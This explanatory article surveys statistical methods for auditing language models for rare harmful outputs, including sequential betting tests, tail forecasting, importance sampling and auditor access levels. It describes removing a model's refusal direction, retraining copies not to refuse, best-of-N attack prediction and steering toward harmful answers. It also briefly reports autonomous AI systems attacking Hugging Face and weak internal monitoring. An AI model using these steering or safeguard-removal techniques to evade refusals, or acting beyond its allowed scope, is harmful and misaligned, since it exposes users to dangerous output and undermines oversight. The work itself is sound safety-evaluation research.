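A fixed bet can lose money even when the model is worse than it should be. Suppose *q* is 0.9, the auditor bets on 0.6, and the true accuracy in the subgroup is 0.8. After 80 passes and 20 failures, the $1 has shrunk to about one cent. A bet on 0.8 would have turned it into about $85. LR-UI lets the auditor move towards the better bet as answers come in.

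The Shiryaev–Roberts versions help an auditor who takes a while to find the weakness. If the auditor bets the whole dollar on 0.6 from the start, 20 early passes reduce it to $0.0003. If the auditor instead divides the dollar into fifty stakes of two cents, one for each possible starting point, the stake for query 21 is still intact after those passes, and it is about 66 times as large as what remains of the single bet. But an auditor who knows the weakness from the beginning then bets only a small part of the dollar on it at the first query.

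### Why a pass has to wait until query *m*

An auditor can report a failure mode at any time but cannot declare a pass before query *m*. Suppose *m* is 40 and the first 30 answers are all correct. The auditor might keep testing sound subgroups, or might switch to a weak one at query 40 and stay there. The data up to query 30 are the same in both cases, so a test that often declared a pass at query 30 in the first case would do so just as often in the second, where it would be wrong. Zhou and colleagues prove that any anytime-valid test with a 5% error limit therefore has at most a 5% chance of correctly declaring a pass before query *m*.

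The method starts betting against the auditor's hypothesis at query *m*, and from then on each correct answer raises the wealth. Earlier answers guide the search but don't count towards a pass. With *q* = 0.9, it takes 29 correct answers in a row to turn $1 into $20, even with the largest possible bets, so if *m* = 40, the model can pass at query 68 at the earliest.

A pass only shows that this strategy had not settled on a failure mode. It means that the model has none only if the strategy is good enough that, whenever a failure mode exists, the subgroups it selects eventually score below *q*. Zhou and colleagues prove that with such a strategy, the two hypotheses become exact opposites as *m* grows without limit. Random sampling combined with a good enough predictive model can meet this condition, as can some bandit rules. But the proof does not establish how large *m* has to be, so an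 auditor who passes a model after 68 queries cannot use it to claim that the model has no failure modes.

### Altered exam results and real clinical notes

The first experiment used 448 science questions from the GPQA dataset. Zhou and colleagues assigned a probability of a correct answer to each combination of subject and level, rather than testing a real model. The threshold was 0.85, which biology and physics always met. In chemistry, accuracy was 0.25–0.40 for a large weakness, 0.50–0.75 for a medium one, 0.60–0.77 for a small one and 0.92–0.96 for a healthy model. They ran each method 100 times with up to 250 queries per run and *m* = 40.

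The main adaptive auditor retrained a small set of neural networks after every answer and usually asked the questions that the networks predicted the model was most likely to fail. It had no access to the subject labels. Of the four e-processes, SR-LR-UI found the weakness most often. An auditor who knew about the weakness from the start could detect it in as few as 15 to 25 queries.

Auditors who followed a fixed plan did much worse, and the weak models frequently passed their audits. Those passes were correct by the test's definition, because the fixed plans did not identify the weakness, but they would have misled a regulator who read "passed" as "robust". No method falsely reported a failure mode in a healthy model, though the better auditors needed more queries before they could declare a pass.

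The second experiment tested a real system that extracts information about patients' housing, mental health and other social circumstances from clinical notes. Human experts had annotated 81 notes in 28 categories, giving 2,268 comparisons. The system agreed with them 88% of the time overall, but only 58% of the time in its worst category. Eleven of the 28 categories fell below the threshold of 0.83. Over 40 runs, SR-LR-UI again detected the problem most often and with the fewest queries, apart from an auditor that already knew which categories were weak. The adaptive auditor learned to sample the weak categories more often, with a correlation of −0.84 between a category's accuracy and how often it was sampled.

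Both weaknesses were large targets. Chemistry made up 42% of the GPQA questions, and the 11 weak categories made up 39% of the comparisons.

The experiments also defined a failure mode as a subgroup of at least 5% of inputs, but infants account for only 1% of the questions in the medicines audit. The smallest qualifying subgroup that includes all of them would be four fifths other patients, and the model would answer 96% of that subgroup's questions safely. With *q* = 0.9, the model's hypothesis would be true, even though the model gets a fifth of infant doses wrong. The guarantee holds only if every query comes from a subgroup of the stated size, so an auditor who sent only infant questions might well reach $20 against that true hypothesis. For infants to qualify as a subgroup, the auditor would have to set ε at 1% or lower before starting.

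Outside auditors often write their own questions. Zhou and colleagues warn that the conclusion then applies to the auditor's mix of questions rather than to what users ask. A failure mode found this way may be rarer than ε in real use.

### Testing against a 0.1% failure limit

For dangerous behaviour, a regulator may want a limit of 0.1%, far stricter than the thresholds in these experiments. An auditor would need many queries to show that a model meets such a limit, but relatively few to show that a model far exceeds it.

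Suppose the auditor tests the hypothesis that the model fails on at most 0.1% of infant questions and bets on a rate of 5%. A failure multiplies the auditor's wealth by 0.05/0.001 = 50, and a safe answer multiplies it by 0.951. A failure at any of the first 19 queries therefore takes the wealth above $20. The model actually fails on 20% of these questions, so the auditor has a 98.6% chance of seeing a failure within 19 queries and needs about five queries on average.

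The auditor must confirm a failure before counting it. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of safe answers would flag about 1.1% of all answers from a model exactly at the limit. The auditor's wealth would then grow by an average of 49% per query even though the hypothesis is true, and Ville's inequality would no longer apply.

To certify that the failure rate is below 0.1%, the auditor has to bet on a lower one. With a bet on 0.05%, each safe answer multiplies the wealth by 1.0005, so reaching $20 takes 5,987 safe answers in a row, or about six days of testing at 1,000 queries a day. Each failure adds about 1,385 safe answers to the number required. A model with a true rate of 0.05% has only a 5% chance of answering 5,987 queries without a failure, and the auditor would need nearly 20,000 queries on average to certify it.

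### Estimating an average with the option to stop

An auditor who wants to estimate the failure rate can use the same betting method to build a confidence sequence, which is a series of intervals with one for each query. With a probability of at least 95%, all of the intervals contain the true rate. The auditor starts with a separate $1 to bet against each possible failure rate. After each query, the interval contains the rates for which that $1 has not grown to $20.

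In a simple version, the auditor spreads each dollar evenly over all the alternative rates. After *n* safe answers and no failures, the wealth against a failure rate *v* is

1 / [(*n* + 1)(1 − *v*)<sup>*n*</sup>]

After 300 safe answers, the upper end of the interval is 2.9%, compared with 1% for a fixed sample of the same size. The auditor needs 984 safe answers to bring it down to 1%. The interval is wider because it allows the auditor to stop at any time without choosing an alternative in advance.

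*CELEUS* (2026) presents a method that makes the intervals shrink faster. It draws test cases from a fixed pool with unequal probabilities, as in active testing, and uses a surrogate model to predict the losses. After each draw, it calculates a new estimate of the pool's average loss:

(measured losses so far + predicted losses for the other cases)/*N* + (measured loss − predicted loss)/(*Nq*)

Here *N* is the size of the pool and *q* is the probability of drawing the latest case. The first term still counts that case among "the other cases". In the earlier pool of five dose questions, drawing the infant question first gives 0.2 + 0.4/(5 × 0.6) = 33%, and drawing an adult question first gives 0.2 − 0.1/(5 × 0.1) = 0%. Those outcomes have probabilities of 60% and 40%, so the average is exactly the true rate of 20%. The auditor can bet on the estimate because it is right on average at every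 draw, whatever happened before.

The table shows the median number of labelled cases needed to reach a 95% interval five percentage points wide. The middle column gives results for the CELEUS interval with randomly drawn cases and no surrogate.

| Benchmark | Standard e-process, random cases | CELEUS interval, random cases | CELEUS |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 6,889 | 3,844 | 3,156 |
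| MMLU (academic subjects) | 8,144 | 5,110 | 3,242 |
| AG News (news topics) | 15,336 | 8,298 | 5,840 |

CELEUS needed 54% to 62% fewer labels than the standard e-process. Most of that reduction came from the better interval, and the rest came from the surrogate and the choice of cases. An earlier method, Cer-Eval, used the same data to group the cases and to calculate its interval. In a synthetic test, its final interval missed the true value 16% of the time, against a stated limit of 5%. CELEUS's interval missed it 2% of the time.

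These savings are relative to another method that allows stopping at any time. By the usual approximate formula, a random sample of about 1,540 questions gives a 95% interval no wider than five points, whatever the model's score. CELEUS needed at least twice as many labels, so an auditor who only wants an interval of that width and is willing to fix the sample size in advance would do better with the random sample. Like the standard version of active testing, CELEUS saves labels rather than queries. On SST-2, it needs 68,221 queries before the first label.

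Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, study a method meant to save queries. They use earlier models' results on the same benchmark to predict which questions a new model will get right, and query the new model only on the questions they select. They report no single figure for the saving because no selection rule was best on all their synthetic datasets. Random selection was often competitive with the adaptive rules and sometimes beat them.

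Their analysis suggests that the interval shrinks slowly because the auditor has to keep every bet small. As in active testing, questions with a small chance of selection carry large weights, so with larger bets one surprising answer could push the wealth below zero. The predictions also became less useful when the new model differed more from the earlier ones. Some methods used all 500 questions in a pool without reaching the desired width.

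### Stopping when the estimate seems settled

Some evaluators use simpler stopping rules without an anytime-valid guarantee. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) reports that estimated failure rates settle after about 20 to 50 samples per prompt, and suggests stopping once they do. This can end testing too early when failures are rare. If a prompt produces a dangerous answer 1% of the time, there is a 61% chance that 50 samples will all be safe, and the estimated failure rate will then appear to have settled at zero.

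In *Knowing When to Stop*, Pilditch (2026), of the UK AI Security Institute, presents a program called optstop. It starts from a prior distribution for the model's score, updates it with each batch of answers and stops when the 97% credible interval is narrow enough. A credible interval contains the true value with the stated probability if the prior and the statistical model are right. Pilditch argues that this probability depends only on the prior and the data, so the reason for stopping doesn't affect it.

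In nine tests, each with about 200 questions and ten attempts per question, optstop would have cut the planned 2,000 trials by between 57% and 97%. Its scores differed from those of the full runs by 0.6 percentage points on average. However, its intervals lack the guarantee that an e-process provides. In a simulation with questions of varying difficulty, nominal 94% intervals contained the true value only about 80% of the time.

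The program also has a safeguard for rare events. When the estimated score is below 1%, the interval has to be five times narrower before testing can stop. Pilditch designed this for dangerous capabilities, where a single success in many attempts matters. The safeguard does not apply to scores near 100%, so it does not help an auditor who scores safe answers as 1 and rare failures as 0. Reversing the scores would activate the safeguard, but the program's model for yes/no results cannot represent a rate below about 0.25% on any question. An auditor therefore could not use the program to show that a model meets a 0.1% limit, however many queries they sent.

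## The case for estimating rare behaviour from output probabilities

Counting failures discards information because a language model picks its words partly at random. An assistant might answer two dosage questions safely even though its chance of giving a dangerous answer was 5% on the first and one in a billion on the second. An auditor who counts failures would record the same result for both.

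Some researchers try to measure the chance of a rare behaviour directly from the model's output probabilities. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If a dangerous answer consists of three tokens with probabilities of 2%, 50% and 90%, the model will give that answer 0.9% of the time. An auditor who can get the probabilities of those three tokens learns this from a single query, while one who sees only text would need about 330 queries for a 95% chance of seeing the answer at least once.

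### Asking the same question 10,000 times

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how much is missed by checking only one answer to a request. They gave five open models 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, without special wording to get around safety training. They first took one answer per request by always choosing the most probable token, then sampled 10,000 answers at random.

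| Model | Requests with a harmful single answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The number of samples can also change which model looks safer. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B in small samples, but to more requests than Qwen2.5-7B after about 1,000 answers per request.

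These figures depend heavily on the judge's accuracy. If a judge wrongly flags one safe answer in 10,000, it will flag at least one answer on 63% of requests even if the model never gives a harmful one. The judge here was probably better than that, since it flagged answers from Olmo-3-7B on only 17.9% of requests, but it may make more mistakes on other models' answers.

### Forecasting from the ten riskiest prompts

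Few auditors have the query budget to sample 10,000 answers per prompt, and real users will send many prompts that nobody tested. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict from a small test set how bad the worst of those prompts will be. They start from each prompt's elicitation probability, the probability that a randomly sampled answer to it shows the behaviour in question.

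They forecast three measures of risk. Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among all the prompts that users send. Behaviour frequency is the share of prompts with an elicitation probability above some threshold, such as 50%. Aggregate risk is the probability of at least one failure if the model answers each of *n* prompts once:

1 − (1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>) … (1 − *p*<sub>n</sub>)

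Aggregate risk can be high even when every prompt looks safe. If each of 100,000 prompts has a one in 100,000 chance of eliciting a harmful behaviour, the chance that at least one of them does is 63%.

To make a forecast, the auditor converts each elicitation probability *p* into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln *p*)

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs and lows, suggests a simple pattern among the highest scores. If *S* is the share of prompts that score above ψ, then ln *S* should fall in a straight line as ψ rises:

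ln *S* = *a*ψ + *b*

The auditor fits *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in the test set, then sets *S* = 1/*n* to find the score that only one prompt in *n* should exceed, ψ = −(ln *n* + *b*)/*a*. The corresponding elicitation probability is exp(−exp(−ψ)).

Suppose an auditor tests 1,000 prompts about doses, and the highest elicitation probability is one in 10,000 and the tenth highest is one in a million. Then about one prompt in 1,000 reaches a score of −2.22 and one in 100 reaches −2.63. On a line through these two points, the score rises by 0.41 for every tenfold increase in the number of prompts.

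| Number of prompts | Score of the worst prompt | Its elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | −2.63 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | −2.22 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | −1.81 | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | −1.41 | about 1 in 60 |

Querying the worst test prompt 5,000 times would probably produce no failures. But among 100,000 prompts, the auditor should expect one that fails about once in 60 attempts.

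Small changes in the test results can move the forecast a lot. If the highest elicitation probability had been one in 50,000 instead of one in 10,000, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would have been about one in 760. Fitting the line to ten scores reduces the influence of each one, but Jones and colleagues warn that their forecasts are still sensitive to the particular test set.

### How accurate the forecasts were

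Jones and colleagues tested their method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 prompts for each substance. They used test sets of 100, 500 or 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst-query risk among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They did this for two Claude models and their base versions, which had not yet been trained as assistants. For comparison, they also used a log-normal method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores in the test set instead of fitting a line to the ten highest scores.

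The straight-line forecasts were wrong by 1.7 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) on average, compared with 2.4 for the log-normal method. Most were accurate enough to be useful, with 72% falling within one order of magnitude of the truth. If the 1.7 average and the 72% cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

Underestimates are the more dangerous mistake because they can lead a developer to release an unsafe model. The straight line underestimated the risk 34% of the time, and the log-normal method 72% of the time. The difference between the methods was larger for behaviour frequency, where the straight line was off by about 0.8 orders of magnitude on average and the log-normal method by 3.3 to 4.0.

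Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed sentence of harmful instructions, or of a keyword in it. This is quick for anyone who can get token probabilities, but it ignores all other wordings of the same instructions. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues used text alone, sampling 100 to 500 answers per prompt and counting the share that contained a telltale keyword. The average error for worst-query risk was only 0.17 orders of magnitude.

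An outside auditor could copy this version, but 100 prompts with 100 answers each would take 10,000 queries, or ten days at 1,000 a day. This version also works only if some prompts produce failures fairly often. A prompt with an elicitation probability of one in 10,000 has a 99% chance of producing no failures in 100 answers, so an auditor who could see only text could not have obtained the scores in the dose example.

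The forecasts also assume that the test prompts come from the same distribution as the real ones. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when users change their behaviour or attackers adapt. Even if the distribution stays the same, a small test set can miss a whole kind of prompt. If one dose question in 5,000 concerns a rare kidney condition, a set of 1,000 test prompts has an 82% chance of including none of them, while 100,000 real prompts will include about twenty. A line fitted to the other prompts gives no information about the model's answers to those twenty.

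### Importance sampling with two possible answers

Importance sampling makes it cheaper to estimate a very small elicitation probability. The auditor draws answers from a different distribution, called the proposal, in which failures are common. In most recent work, the proposal is an altered copy of the audited model. The auditor then weights each answer to correct for the alteration:

estimate = (1/*k*) × (*w*<sub>1</sub>*h*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*h*<sub>2</sub> + … + *w*<sub>k</sub>*h*<sub>k</sub>), where *w*<sub>i</sub> = *p*(*x*<sub>i</sub>)/*q*(*x*<sub>i</sub>)

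Here *k* is the number of answers, and *h*<sub>i</sub> is 1 if answer *x*<sub>i</sub> is a failure and 0 if it is safe. The audited model gives *x*<sub>i</sub> with probability *p*(*x*<sub>i</sub>), and the proposal gives it with probability *q*(*x*<sub>i</sub>). The estimate is right on average as long as the proposal can produce every failure that the audited model can.

Suppose a model can give only two answers to a question, a dangerous one with probability 0.1% and a safe one with probability 99.9%. The proposal gives each answer half the time, so each dangerous answer gets a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. If 50 of 100 answers are dangerous, the estimate is 50 × 0.002/100 = 0.1%, and if 55 are dangerous, it is 0.11%. The typical error is about a tenth of the true rate. Random sampling from the audited model would need about 100,000 queries to be that accurate.

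If a model could give only two answers, an auditor who knew their probabilities would not need to sample. Sampling is useful because a real model can phrase a dangerous answer in too many ways for anyone to list them all and add up their probabilities.

Wu and Hilton (2024) first formulated this problem for language models in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They fed random strings of tokens to small models with one to four layers and estimated how often a particular token would be the most likely next one. The true rates were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method could run the model 65,536 times, and the reference values came from 4.3 billion runs.

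Wu and Hilton used importance sampling, favouring input strings that made the target token more likely. This worked better than fitting a distribution to the model's internal activity and extrapolating from it, and both methods beat random sampling. However, importance sampling has to find some inputs that cause the failure. If a model computed a cryptographic hash, which scrambles its input irreversibly, nobody could find an input that gives a chosen output, but the probability of that output would be easy to estimate by treating the outputs as random. Wu and Hilton therefore remain interested in methods that study the model's internals instead of searching for examples.

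### Steering a model towards harmful answers

Angell and colleagues apply importance sampling to full answers from modern chat models. They compare a model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests to find a direction associated with refusing. Removing part of the activity along that direction makes the model refuse less often.

If the steering is too strong, the altered model writes answers that the original would almost never give, and the weights become erratic. To prevent this, the auditor can blend the two models' token probabilities, or switch back to the original model after the first few tokens. Angell and colleagues use a tenth of the requests to choose the settings, then keep those settings for the rest.

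Estimates based on output probabilities matched those from brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate rates of around one in 10,000. At that rate, 500 ordinary queries would produce no failures 95% of the time.

The comparison is less informative about the rarest failures. The brute-force figures came from 10,000 answers per request. If a request produces a failure once in 10,000 answers on average, a sample of that size would contain no failures 37% of the time. Angell and colleagues left out requests with no failures in the brute-force sample, so they could not check their lowest estimates this way.

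The same study also found that an accurate estimate for one prompt may be a poor guide to a slightly different one. Grok-3 reworded 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, none of them meant to trick the models. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer rose from about one in a million to 19% with the worst rewording. An auditor interested in ordinary use would have to repeat the estimate for many wordings.

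Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, tested importance sampling on much rarer events. They retrained a copy of the model to make the event common, with a penalty for moving too far from the original. Most of their tests used events whose true probabilities they could calculate accurately, such as the appearance of a particular token. For such events with probabilities between one in 10 million and one in a billion, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as random sampling, after accounting for training. However, the training directly raised the probability of the chosen token, and an auditor looking for dangerous medical advice would rarely have such a precise target.

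Deliberately producing failures can be dangerous when the audited model is an agent. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) points out that importance sampling causes many failures during the evaluation. An auditor who steers an agent towards deleting databases should therefore make sure the agent has no access to real ones.

### Failures that the proposal rarely produces

An importance-sampling estimate can look precise but be wrong if the proposal rarely produces one kind of failure. Suppose a model recommends a dangerous dose for an infant in two ways. It misplaces a decimal point with probability 0.06% and confuses pounds with kilograms with probability 0.04%, for a total failure rate of 0.1%. The steered copy used as the proposal misplaces the decimal point in half of its answers but confuses the units in only one in 100,000.

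In 99.5% of audits with 500 samples, the auditor will see no unit errors. The estimate will then be close to 0.06%, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.055% to 0.065%, which excludes the true rate. In the other 0.5% of audits, a single unit error gets a weight of 40 and pushes the estimate above 8%. The estimates are right on average only because these rare, huge overestimates balance the many underestimates.

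The auditor cannot detect this problem from the weights, because the decimal errors all have the same weight and the results look stable. Yang and colleagues make the same point about the effective sample size, a common diagnostic that measures how evenly the weight is spread over the observed answers. It can stay high no matter how poorly the proposal covers failures that nobody has observed.

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, show how large the underestimate can be. They generated stories with a small model and estimated how often the stories were toxic, using proposals built for a strict definition of toxicity. They then reused the samples with a wider definition that included milder cases.

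| Method | Toxic stories per 100,000, strict definition | Toxic stories per 100,000, widest definition |
|---|---|---|
| Brute-force reference | 4.4 | 28.9 |
| Steered proposal, as in Angell and colleagues | 4.5 | 12.1 |
| Twisted SMC, another proposal method | 4.7 | 11.3 |
| Weighted Ensemble, using internal activity | 4.2 | 28.5 |
| Weighted Ensemble, using only the toxicity score | 4.4 | 33.0 |

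Both proposal methods were accurate for the failures they were built to find, but missed about 60% of the total under the wider definition. An auditor could build a new proposal for the wider definition, but would have no reason to do so unless they had already thought of the milder cases.

Mixing some samples from the original model into the proposal limits the weights and allows a valid but loose upper confidence bound. A minimum chance of selection has a similar effect in active testing. But if 50 of the 500 answers came from the original model, there would be only about a 2% chance that any of those 50 contained a unit error.

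### Copying answers that begin to go wrong

The Weighted Ensemble method in the table takes all its text from the original model, not an altered one, and spends more of the budget on unfinished answers that seem likely to end in failure.

Suppose the auditor starts 100 answers to a question about dosage and pauses them after a few words. Two seem likely to recommend an overdose, and 98 look safe. The auditor replaces the two with 50 copies drawn from them, keeps 50 answers drawn from the other 98, and lets the model finish them all. The 50 copies together still represent 2% of the model's answers, so each counts for 0.04%. If ten of the copies recommend an overdose and none of the other answers do, the estimated failure rate is 10 × 0.04% = 0.4%.

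The estimate is right on average even if the auditor sorts the unfinished answers badly, but poor sorting makes it less precise. In one test with a failure rate of about one in 80,000, the best versions sorted the answers by the model's internal activity and were about twice as efficient as random sampling. The version that used only a toxicity score needed about 2.6 times as many samples as random sampling.

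Liu and colleagues also compared the methods on harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, with 1,024 samples per run. On a disinformation request with a true rate of 2.6%, estimates over five runs averaged 2.2% for Weighted Ensemble with internal activity and 1.8% for both the score-only version and the steered proposal. At such a high failure rate, the average of five random samples of the same size would typically be within 0.2 percentage points of the true rate, so none of these methods had an advantage over random sampling. The steered model also produced harmful answers no more often than the original, which suggests that the steering was too weak for a fair test of Angell and colleagues' method.

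### Finding natural examples with BLOOM-WILT

BLOOM-WILT, an auditing tool released in August 2026, uses token probabilities to find failures that the audited model could plausibly produce by itself, rather than to estimate a failure rate. It extends Anthropic's BLOOM, in which one language model writes scenarios from a short description of a behaviour, runs them as conversations with the audited model and scores the results.

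BLOOM-WILT makes two changes. First, the auditing model revises its strategy based on how earlier conversations scored. Second, the tool steers the audited model's choice of each token. It calculates one set of token probabilities from the normal conversation and another after adding instructions and an opening phrase that encourage the behaviour. It combines the two to favour tokens that are plausible in the normal conversation and lead towards the behaviour. A minimum probability rules out tokens the model would hardly ever choose without the added instructions.

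In tests on four small models and eight behaviours, the tool brought out the behaviour more strongly than BLOOM in 30 of the 32 combinations. For encouragement of self-harm by Qwen3.5-4B, the average score rose from 51% to 100% of the maximum with the same computation. The answers also looked natural by one measure, since the unmodified model gave their tokens an average probability of 56%, compared with 51% for BLOOM's.

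That average does not show how often users would see such answers. A harmful answer may depend on a few unlikely tokens near the beginning, after which every token is likely. Five tokens with a 2% probability each have a combined probability of about one in 300 million, yet they would hardly affect the average over a long answer.

An auditor could try to estimate the failure rate by applying importance-sampling weights to the tool's answers for a fixed prompt. But the minimum probability rules out some answers that the model can give, including some failures, so the estimate would tend to be too low.

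### What an outside auditor can use

Many of these methods require more access than an auditor ordinarily has, though the requirements differ a good deal between methods. Whether developers should provide more access is a separate question.

| Method | Access needed |
|---|---|
| Tail forecast from repeated answers | Text only |
| Tail forecast from the probability of a fixed answer | Token probabilities for text that the auditor supplies |
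| Weighted Ensemble, score only | Text, and the ability to make the model continue an unfinished answer |
| BLOOM-WILT | Token probabilities at every step, and control over which token comes next |
| Weighted Ensemble with internal activity | The model's internal activity |
| Steered proposal | The model's weights |
| Retrained proposal | The model's weights and the ability to train a copy |

Two other methods work with text alone. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, predict how many harmful requests will succeed if an attacker keeps trying. The auditor makes *n* attempts at each request and uses the spread of success rates to estimate a number α, which describes how quickly further attempts pay off. The predicted share of requests that succeed within *N* attempts is

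1 − (1 − share that succeeded within *n* attempts) × (*n*/*N*)<sup>α</sup>

If 40% of requests succeed within 100 attempts and α is 0.3, the prediction for 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.6 × 0.1<sup>0.3</sup>, or 70%. In experiments with the same numbers of attempts, the predictions were wrong by an average of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simple baseline. The formula assumes that success rates follow a beta distribution, which implies that every request will succeed eventually. If some requests never succeed, predictions for very large numbers of attempts will be too high.

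The other method searches over prompts. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, start with random prompts and keep those with the most severe answers, such as the longest. They make small changes to these prompts to get a new set whose answers are at least as severe, and repeat. If each round keeps the worst tenth, and a fifth of the prompts reach the target severity after two rounds, the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.2%. The method produced estimates for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with as few as 200 evaluations.

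Eshra and colleagues studied only overlong and repetitive answers, and tested these two models only for overlong ones. The method needs a graded measure of severity to show which prompts are getting closer to a failure. A medicines audit could use the recommended dose divided by the safe maximum, but many harms have no such scale. The prompts are also artificial strings of tokens rather than questions from users, and Eshra and colleagues say that their probabilities do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in deployment. To estimate that frequency, an auditor would need a way to generate small variations on realistic dose questions and to know how often users ask each one.

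## The case for deeper access over more queries

The auditors in the previous sections take their query budget as given and try to get more out of it. Others think this is a poor use of effort. The developer sets the budget and also decides what else the auditor may see, so an auditor who can negotiate may gain more from better access than from better queries.

Suppose the medicines assistant's underlying model gives a dangerous dose in 1% of its answers, and a separate safety filter blocks 99% of those. Users then see a dangerous dose once in 10,000 answers. An auditor who can query only the finished product needs 29,956 random queries for a 95% chance of seeing one, which takes a month at 1,000 queries a day. If the developer turns the filter off, 299 queries give the same chance of seeing the model fail. If the auditor can also submit text directly to the filter, 299 dangerous answers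 written in advance give the same chance of seeing one get through. With about 600 requests, the auditor has a 90% chance of finding both weaknesses.

Multiplying the two rates gives the rate at which users receive dangerous answers only if the filter misses the model's own dangerous answers about as often as it misses the auditor's. Even with this limitation, the saving in queries is far larger than Liu and colleagues achieved by choosing test cases well for models that write free text.

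### White-box and outside-the-box access

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) made the first full argument for this view in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. They point out that a tester who sees only a system's answers cannot study its parts separately, as in the filter example, and learns little about why the model failed or how to repair it.

White-box access lets an auditor see and alter the model's weights and internal activity. It also provides gradients, which measure how a small change in any part of the input would affect the output. Suppose an auditor wants to know which single replacement in a 20-token prompt is most likely to produce a harmful answer, and the model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. There are about a million possible replacements, and an auditor with only black-box access has to use a query on each one they try. With gradients, the auditor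 can estimate the effect of all of them from one pass through the model. The estimates are rough, so the auditor then checks the few hundred most promising replacements by running them.

An auditor with the weights can also retrain the model. If the model refuses to explain how to make a toxin, the auditor can train a copy not to refuse and test whether the copy can explain it correctly.

Casper and colleagues also want "outside-the-box" access, meaning the developer's documents, code, training data and internal test results. They conclude that auditors should always state what access they had, because readers need to know this to interpret the results.

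### What each access level adds

Charnock and colleagues, who include Casper, turned these distinctions into three levels of access. Access Level 1 is the minimum described earlier, and the other two add to it.

| Level | Access to the model | Information from the developer | Possible use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Answers and written reasoning, a version without safety training, filters on or off | System prompt, list of safeguards, brief statements about internal tests | Minor updates and low-risk models |
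| 2 | Also token probabilities, some internal activity, the filters' verdicts, retraining on the auditor's data | Also the methods, sample sizes and confidence intervals of internal tests | Large jumps in capability |
| 3 | Also full internal activity, gradients and direct tests of the filters | Also full internal reports and transcripts of adversarial tests | Release decisions that depend on the result |

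Most of these additions reduce false negatives. A version without safety training shows what the model can do when it does not refuse. The model's written reasoning can help an auditor tell whether it failed a task because it couldn't do it or because it held back. Retraining gives a more reliable upper limit on the model's capabilities. Charnock and colleagues also cite studies in which tests of a model's internals found dangerous capabilities that ordinary queries had missed.

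Token probabilities reduce random error in both directions, and one query that returns them can replace hundreds that return only text. Evaluators reduce false positives mainly by spending more time and by comparing their findings with information from the developer.

Level 1 can provide very little information. In one evaluation, OpenAI only attested to METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. Level 2 would include the sample sizes and confidence intervals that Kaur rarely found in public reports.

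Longer evaluations can also be less accurate. Charnock and colleagues note that a model may change so much over twenty business days that the company releases a quite different version from the one the evaluators tested.

### Examining the company as well as the model

An auditor with unlimited queries to the finished model would still miss some risks. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the example of an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face. The problem arose long before outsiders usually test a model, so a test of the final version could not have caught it. A company may also use a model internally for months before releasing it. The danger during that time depends partly on whether the company's monitors cover every use of the model and how staff respond to warnings.

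METR had already tried examining whole companies. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating company gave METR its most capable internal models and their raw reasoning, along with non-public information about how the company used and monitored AI. The companies approved which non-public information METR could disclose.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every leading AI company host a permanent team of outside evaluators, and committed Anthropic to doing so whatever its competitors did. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei promises "ongoing, employee-like access" and compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise on September 12.

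*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published later that month by GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, recommends that companies start immediately. It suggests assessing how companies monitor their internal agents, what those agents have permission to do, and whether the models are aligned. It also calls for continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and a clear procedure for raising concerns.

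### What METR learned from unpublished evidence

In August 2026, Anthropic published a report on the risks from its models and kept a fuller version for internal use. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the internal version for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on the safeguards or alignment training.

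Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led METR to think that the company's monitoring, an important safeguard, was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An outsider could hardly have learned this by sending queries, because users do not see what the monitors catch or miss. The examples did not change METR's overall judgement.

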